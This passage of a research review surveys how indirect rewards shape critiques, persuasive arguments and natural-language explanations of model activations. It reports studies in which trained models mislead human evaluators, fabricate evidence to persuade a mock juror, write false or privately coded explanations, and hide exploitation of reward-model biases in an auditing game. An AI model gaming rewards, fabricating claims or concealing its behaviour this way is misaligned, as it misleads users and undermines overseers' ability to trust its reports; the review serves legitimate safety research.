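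The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from the contractor's own notes. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, missed a serious problem, contained a nitpick or contained a fake problem, and on how good it was overall. The reward model learned to predict only the overall rating. Contractors had instructions to favor accurate critiques, but a critique that named the planted bug and invented another could still receive the highest overall rating.

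Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

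In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so files in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT caught this, but it also objected that the program opened files only for reading, which isn't much of a fault because the user hadn't asked for more.

### More bugs found, more bugs invented

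As with repeated checks of a proof, a longer critique is more likely to catch a bug and also more likely to contain a false claim. McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off throughout the project. To control it, they generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest

score = reward model's rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces a more thorough critique but also more spurious claims. The researchers do not know which balance between the two would be best for training other models.

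CriticGPT invented faults and nitpicked substantially less than ChatGPT, though still much more than people did, so training on human ratings did not make invented faults more common in this case. Before the researchers added the search over 28 critiques, CriticGPT had become too cautious. It could be less thorough than ChatGPT itself on ChatGPT's natural errors, partly because it had learned to leave out types of error that contractors rarely planted.

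The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a starting point for their own reviews. The contractors often deleted some comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than the unaided reviews, so the contractors removed some false claims and left others in.

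It is less clear whether the critic helped people reach correct verdicts. CriticGPT reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. But the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive but false critique could also have lowered a rating.

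Results were more discouraging in a test with known answers. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique of each.

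### Answers that people accept when they are wrong

CriticGPT's raters usually knew about a real fault before they read a critique. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who had little time and no prior knowledge of a fault. The researchers trained models to produce answers rather than critiques, but in one of the two tasks the model also had to argue for its answer.

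That task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. The actor, Llama-2-7B, chose an answer and defended it. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, collected for Khan and colleagues' debate study. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two chatbot replies.

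In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs for difficult problems. A pilot study had found that people checked such programs by writing two or three simple tests. The reward imitated this check. It was 1 if a program passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise. A program had to pass all the official tests, 34 on average, to count as correct.

Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer against its passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the actor before or after training. The table compares the two versions on 250 questions per task.

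| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The actors' accuracy barely improved. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the actor got wrong, so it compares how convincing each version's wrong answers were.

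The reading actor made up evidence both before and after training, but some of its earlier inventions were nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained actor invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and it stopped arguing for one answer and then switching to the other. The trained programming actor wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. In one pair of wrong programs, the original actor's passed 58.1% of the official tests and the trained actor's passed 32.6%. The original actor's program was clearly structured, so evaluators quickly saw that it missed a condition. They couldn't follow the trained actor's program, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all.

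Wen and colleagues also trained actors with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the original, imperfect rewards. The researchers conclude that the actors had learned to exploit human weaknesses because of flaws in those original rewards.

### A reward model that had not read the passage

The reward model was not given the passage that the human evaluators could read. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this when they tried to build on the original code, and reported it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination posted on LessWrong in December 2025. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the actor's argument, so unless one answer was implausible on its face, it could score only how good the argument sounded.

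The actor was not much better informed, because the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. With such a passage, an actor can do little except guess and defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the code themselves, the trained actors gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

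With the original set-up and the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training result: the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave the full passage to both the actor and the reward model. This required a newer actor, Llama-3.1-8B, because the old one could not read texts that long. They also had the actor reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose to over 70% as the reward rose. (They give the starting accuracy as 36% in one place and 49% in another, when guessing would give 50%.)

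In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new actor and instructions but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the actor. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text was therefore not enough to produce reward hacking by itself, although they attribute the hacking entirely to it in their summary. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. That definition excludes Wen and colleagues' main finding, that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. Nobody has shown the new actors' arguments to human evaluators, so it is unknown whether the run with shortened passages produced more convincing mistakes.

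Some of the original researchers replied in the same post that the flawed reward models were part of the design, and that they had never prompted the actors to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They had withheld the passage, as earlier debate experiments had done, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also said that developers who lack the computing power to train on long texts commonly shorten them.

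Chandna and colleagues object that this reward model could not tell a real quotation from an invented one, whereas judges in Khan and colleagues' debates could at least rely on verified quotations. They also say that the paper never mentioned that the text was missing. An appendix does leave the passage out of its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the actor's inputs, even though the actor saw the beginning of it, so readers could hardly have known from the appendix that the reward model did not see the passage.

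The table shows what the re-examination covered.

| Part of the original study | Problem found | Retested |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | No passage for the reward model; most passages too short for the actor | Yes, without human evaluators; accuracy rose after the changes |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | The same, and the reward model had also learned without passages | No |
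| Programming | About a third of problem descriptions cut short; programs limited to 384 tokens | No |
| Human judgements of the finished answers | None | No |

The human results are still valid measurements of the original actors. People did accept more of their wrong answers, even though they could consult the passage. But the reading task no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the reward model see the text. The evidence from the programming task is stronger. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

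### Blind and perverse rewards

The missing passage helps separate two ways a reward can fail. A reward is blind if true and false texts that are otherwise alike score the same on average, and perverse if the false ones score higher. Suppose a model knows five true facts about a subject. If a blind reward raises the score for each specific-sounding fact, the model has no reason to lie about those five, but it can score higher by inventing a sixth. Under a perverse reward, it would also score higher by replacing the five true facts with false ones. Better sources would therefore reduce falsehoods under a blind reward, but a model trained on a perverse one would score higher by ignoring them.

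It can be hard to tell from the scores when evaluators have missed something. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people who had chosen between two texts failed to notice 91% of the times the experimenter secretly swapped their choice. In a separate test, when half of the preferences used to train a reward model were corrupted, selecting answers by its score was no better than picking at random, yet the scores kept rising. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when evaluators see only part of what a model did.

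Wen and colleagues' reading rewards depended little on correctness, since a reward model without the passage can score little except plausibility. The programming reward depended on the two simplest tests, so a correct program always earned the full reward and a wrong program could never earn more. But every program that passed those two tests earned the same reward, whether or not it was correct. Training could therefore remove the errors that simple tests reveal and leave the others, which evaluators using their own simple tests were also likely to miss.

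CriticGPT's reward seems to have favored accurate critiques at least a little. Its raters knew which bug had been planted, and the trained critic invented fewer faults than ChatGPT did.

The evaluators' own approval may have become perverse in one case. The reading actors got about half of the questions right. When exactly half of the answers are right,

share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 1 − 2 × evaluators' error rate

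With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after training. The difference between how often they accepted right and wrong answers fell from about +14 points to −17, so they became more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. If developers had then trained on new three-minute judgements of this actor's answers, they would have been rewarding mistakes. With the general reward model, the difference fell from about +18 points to +4, so evaluators could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. These are rough estimates from 250 questions, but they suggest that training against a reward that doesn't track correctness can make later human feedback actively misleading.

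### Changing political opinions

In a much larger experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in Britain about 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, *Science*, December 2025). The models wrote political arguments rather than critiques, but a model chosen for changing minds is in the same position as a critic rewarded for winning over a judge. The researchers measured persuasion and also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, while none of the debate-training studies checked their critics' claims.

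Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect was the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A version of GPT-4o with access to web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

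To make models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. The debate experiments also used this best-of-N selection, but here the reward was learned from real changes of opinion. The researchers also trained some models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows results for both methods and two other comparisons, in percentage points.

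| Change | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies of open Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| The same models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, already told to use facts, is told to fabricate them | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The most persuasive of eight prompts also lowered accuracy. It told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly.

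Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages for the whole experiment were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation in the 500, compared with 0.9 overall.

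The inaccuracies do not seem to have changed minds. Telling the large Llama model to fabricate information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. Across all conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product. The reward therefore seems not to depend on whether claims are true. People responded to specific information whether or not it was accurate, and models pushed to provide more of it got more of it wrong.

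Only the reward-model comparison isolates the effect of selecting for persuasion, and the loss of accuracy there was small. OpenAI has not published what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so the much larger drop between them may have other causes. Picking one of 12 replies also applies much weaker pressure than training a model on the same reward.

### Fabricated evidence in mock trials

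Full training on persuasion had a much larger effect in an experiment with a model as the audience. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models played prosecutors in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a claim that went beyond the list was a fabrication. The prosecutor spoke three times to a juror, played by the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and its reward was essentially

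juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief in guilt

The researchers told some jurors to start with a belief of only 0.1. Against these jurors, 100 steps of training raised the smaller prosecutor's average gain from 0.49 to 0.86, and fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

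Wei and colleagues tested which of 42 persuasive strategies were associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the case, the prompt and the prosecutor. False information, misrepresentation and pressing the juror to believe were among the strongest, but so were honest strategies such as logical argument. The reward may have been slightly perverse. It may instead have been blind, if trials with false information contained more claims, since the analysis did not adjust for the number of claims. The experiment shows that fabrication can increase even when the reward doesn't favor false statements over all true ones.

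The prosecutors also got worse at recognising their own fabrications when the researchers asked about them. Additional training made them almost perfect at recognising them, but they still used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies per trial. The reward had not changed, so being able to recognise a false claim gave them no incentive to leave it out.

A direct penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of dishonest or coercive strategy that appeared in a trial. This cut the number of such strategies by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter. Prosecutors that had first imitated honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini achieved a better balance of honesty and persuasiveness. Coercion fell more than distortion did, possibly because the penalty counted each strategy only once per trial, so fabricated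 claims after the first did not reduce the reward further.

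## Explanations of a model's activations rewarded for reconstruction

Critiques and arguments describe something a reader can inspect, such as a proof or a story, but some explanations describe what is happening inside a language model, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces an activation, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about the text so far in a form a reader can't understand.

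In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which presents a way to describe activations in words without knowing the correct descriptions in advance. They trained one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first model's reward is also indirect, and it increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original.

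### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the describing model the verbalizer and the rebuilding model the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads those passages and turns them into a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

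If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, the verbalizer's reward is essentially

reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

To calculate it, subtract one list from the other number by number, square the differences, add them up and put a minus sign in front. A perfect copy earns 0 and anything else earns less. The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

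An FVE of 0 is no better than that constant guess, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense because they had never been given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained them on lists written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each snippet of text, Claude listed the four or five things a language model would be "thinking about" where the snippet stopped. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude had seen only the text, so its lists were guesses about the model's processing, and the researchers acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases.

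The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses GRPO for the open models. The verbalizer writes explanations, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each one to determine its reward. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activations from these explanations. A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned by imitation. The trained systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

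### How a false detail can earn reward

The reward compares two lists of numbers, so it doesn't depend on whether the explanation is readable or true. In early runs without the imitation stage, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even though FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the imitation stage and the KL penalty with keeping the later explanations readable. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

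A readable explanation can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, "the haunted house" may direct a visitor to the right address even if there are no ghosts.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the explanation claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not mention them. To see how such a claim could earn reward, suppose an activation has only three numbers, which stand for Korea, history and music, and the original is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

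| Explanation | Rebuilt activation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Historical records | (0, 1, 0) | −0.40 |
| Historical records, citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.08 |
| Historical records, citing a life of Beethoven | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | −0.72 |

The false reference to the annals raises the reward because it indicates to the reconstructor that the text concerns Korea. The true phrase "Korean historical records" could do this just as well, so the reward doesn't favor falsehood as such. But a verbalizer that hasn't found the true phrase gets a higher reward with the false reference than without it. Single numbers in real activations don't generally represent topics in this way, but a false detail can still bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

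Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims from explanations one at a time. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The results varied too much between texts for the reconstructor to reliably detect false claims.

### More informative, but often wrong

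Training on reconstruction made the explanations more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew what information an explanation should contain, and scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the researchers use them only to compare explanation systems with each other.

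*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test on three smaller open models. It paired similar texts that called for different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answered a question about one text, using either the explanation for that text or the explanation for the other. At the start of reinforcement learning, the judge gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio rose to between about three and eleven. The explanations had therefore gained information specific to each text, beyond its general topic.

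Many of the explanations' claims were still false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split Opus 4.6's explanations into claims and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. For example, one text was the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, but the explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage false claims, although they might have expected it to reduce them.

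Lek and colleagues found worse results in open models. When they tested the four explanation systems that Anthropic had released, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one example, a text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

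When Lek and colleagues repeated the training, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The share of such claims, measured by number or by word count, rose by as much as 11 percentage points. This casts doubt on Anthropic's interpretation of the flat rate, at least for small models.

These measurements assess whether an explanation is accurate about the text, not whether it is faithful to the activation. Suppose a model has read the first line of the couplet and is already planning to end the second with "rabbit". An explanation that describes this plan would be faithful, but a judge comparing it with the text so far could mark it as unsupported. A true statement about the text may also describe something the activation doesn't contain.

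### Starting from false summaries

Much of the explanations' content might come from the imitation stage. Lek and colleagues cite a study that tested this by changing Claude's initial summaries and then using Anthropic's code to train an explanation system for Qwen2.5-7B.

In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence every time, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in its summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage.

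False statements that varied with the text lasted much longer. For a third version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false but related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the truth of the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit to partly correct ones.

| Initial summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
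|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary system's claims less accurate. A developer who looked only at FVE would have seen steady improvement and could not have told which system had learned from false summaries.

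This result may be partly due to a few true words, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it tried to make everything false. An explanation system trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which described the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims were also related to the text, so the reconstructor could learn which false claims went with which kinds of text.

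The robustness study used a small model and only 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Its researchers compare their results with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system, for which they report that 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe themes as more reliable than specifics. But the robustness study states that Anthropic found most claims to be false, whereas Anthropic's paper refers only to a "substantial rate" of false claims. If the three percentages are right, most claims probably were false, since that would hold unless themes made up more than about 60% of them.

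### Details as clues to a theme

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. He changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations by Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B system. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so he concludes that it depends on the general meaning of the text.

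An independent researcher working with Qwen 3.6-27B got a result that at first seems to contradict this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the descriptions of topic and style lowered it by only 0.072. In one explanation, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and Redmond, Washington, became Austin, and the reconstruction was much less accurate.

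The two findings are compatible if the details together indicate a theme. When one detail is changed, the others still indicate mapping software, but when all of them are changed, the reconstructor has little useful information left. This is only a likely explanation, because the tests used different models and measures. It would explain why false names can persist through training, since a wrong name from the right field still helps reconstruction.

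The verbalizer may also have to guess at details because the activation doesn't contain them. When Dingeto trained simple classifiers to read the activations directly, the classifiers recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general meaning. But the imitation stage had taught the verbalizer to write specific passages with examples from the text, so if it keeps to this style, it has to fill in the missing details.

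Dingeto found a different kind of falsehood in small artificial systems, where he knew what every activation should describe. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, as if the verbalizer had learned to write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp and the reconstructor to read "mirror" as "lamp". A second reconstructor, trained separately, depended much less on the coded words but still responded to the true claims. Anthropic's paraphrasing test might miss such a code, because a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a mirror.

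### Adding a check for names and numbers

In July 2026, the researcher working with Qwen 3.6-27B tried to fix the reward. Ordinary training had raised FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but a model judge found that about 90% of the explanations' specific claims had no support in the text. Ten model judges preferred the explanations written after ordinary training to the earlier ones only 54.5% of the time, barely more than chance.

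The researcher then added a fact-checking score to the reconstruction reward:

fact-checking score = names, numbers and similar items found in the source text ÷ all such items in the explanation

An explanation that mentions Jake and the number 17 scores 0.5 if only Jake appears in the text. This is similar to meta-verification in proof checking, except that the check is a simple text search.

| Further training steps | Fact-checking score | FVE |
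|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.4126 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.4172 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.4194 |

The share of items found in the text more than tripled without any loss in reconstruction, though more than half were still missing. The judges now preferred the explanations trained with the new reward 83.6% of the time, which is useful evidence because their preferences were not part of the reward. However, the results were not compared with those from 800 more steps of ordinary training, which might have raised FVE further.

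Exact matching is a crude test of truth. If Mike has died in the text, an explanation that describes him as alive still gets full credit for his name. The number 17 in an explanation counts as false if it is written as "seventeen" in the text. A verbalizer could also raise its score by leaving out doubtful names, or by copying names from the text whether or not they matter to the activation.

The more serious problem is that developers want these explanations to report things that are not in the text. In the couplet example, naming the rhyme the model is planning would count against the explanation if the word had not yet appeared. A verbalizer trained this way for long enough might learn to summarise the input well but describe the model's own processing less reliably.

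Rewarding explanations for claims that affect the reconstruction did not solve the problem either. When Dingeto tried this with two training methods, the reward rose, but his separate claim-by-claim test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mainly merged and rearranged sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

### A reconstructor that considers several possibilities

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead of checking claims. They point out that Anthropic's reward can fail to credit useful information, because the reconstructor outputs a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows it down to east or west is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor's best guess is therefore no closer on average, and the explanation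 gets no extra reward.

In the Flow-NLA method, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the explanation "east or west" is enough to identify it as east. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its explanation helps remove the noise, averaged over many noise levels.

The table compares this method with ordinary reconstruction. The first two results measure how well a judge who saw only the explanation could answer questions about the text and pick its true continuation from ten options.

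| Model explained | Training | Questions about the text | Continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| | Ordinary, repeated | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| | Ordinary, repeated | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% |
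| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary, repeated | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept the explanations about as useful on these two tests and made false or unsupported claims less common, but most claims still lacked support. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. They relied on automated judges and could not attribute the whole difference to the change in reward.

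### Using unreliable explanations in an audit

Demand for such explanations is growing because newer models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in writing. Developers can therefore learn less about its behaviour from its written reasoning.

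Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents, including a fictitious Oxford paper, that reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that this exploitation was the common cause of the target's odd behaviour.

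According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, auditing agents with the explanations succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the target's training data, while agents without them succeeded in less than 3%. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations that linked the behaviour to known biases of reward models. The explanations did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They also did not help when agents could search the documents that had taught the target about the biases, because a simple search found the cause.

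The verbalizer in this game was trained from a copy of the target, so it had the same knowledge of the invented paper. It may have drawn partly on that knowledge instead of reading everything from the activation. This makes little difference to an auditor looking for a lead, but it matters to anyone who treats an explanation as a record of what the target was processing at that moment.

Outside researchers have tried the related task of recovering a secret word that a model was trained to conceal. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how each altered model's activations differed from those of its original, and recovered the word for most of the models.

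Anthropic has also used the explanations to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. For Opus 4.6, the explanations showed such signs on 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The signs became rarer when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more common when they shifted the model's activations in the direction associated with being tested.

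Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. An activation that recorded only artificial wording or the usual benchmark format would respond to the same changes.

Because the explanations contain some false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes instead of relying on individual statements. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens, since recurring claims were more often true in their tests. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so Anthropic tries to corroborate those with other methods before fully trusting them.

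One investigation began when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. The researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much internal features contribute to an output. Some explanations mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the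 model had noticed the discrepancy, and did not treat these mentions as evidence of a plan to deceive.

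## Explanations rewarded for readers' decisions or for passing faithfulness tests

Most people see a model's answer and the reasons it gives, but never a description of its activations. To improve those reasons, researchers have tried rewarding a model either when its explanation leads a reader to a good decision or when the explanation passes a test of faithfulness, which means reporting what actually produced the answer.

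### Hints that help people decide

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded explanations for their effect on readers' decisions. They hold that explanations matter to people's decisions even when they are not fully faithful to the model's reasoning, and that a good explanation helps its reader decide well. In their main task, readers judged whether a person or an AI had written a short Reddit post. They collected 2,260 posts from before ChatGPT's release, then had GPT 5.4 summarise each one and write a new post from the summary.

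Each explanation was a list of two to six hints that began "Look for". The hints gave no verdict because the researchers worried that readers would anchor on one. Three commercial models wrote the first hints, and 2,452 volunteers used them to make 21,263 decisions, of which 51.3% were right, barely better than guessing.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to build a simulated reader. It consists of five small neural networks that take Qwen 3.6's internal representation of a post and its hints, and predict how likely a person is to answer "AI". When two sets of hints accompanied the same new post, the simulator ranked them correctly 64.1% of the time. The researchers then trained Qwen 3.6 with GRPO to write hints, using the reward

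reward = log(simulated reader's probability of deciding correctly)

They also subtracted a KL penalty and a small penalty for length. Because of the logarithm, the same increase in the probability of the correct label earns more when the reader is probably wrong. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. The model saw the post but not the correct label, so to earn the reward it had to work out who had written the post and then move the reader toward that answer.

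In the final test, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. The table shows how often they were right, after adjustment for differences between participants and posts.

| Hints shown | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| From untrained Qwen | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Trained on which hints people preferred | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
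| Trained on the model's own verdicts being right | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Trained on decisions by a model posing as a reader | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
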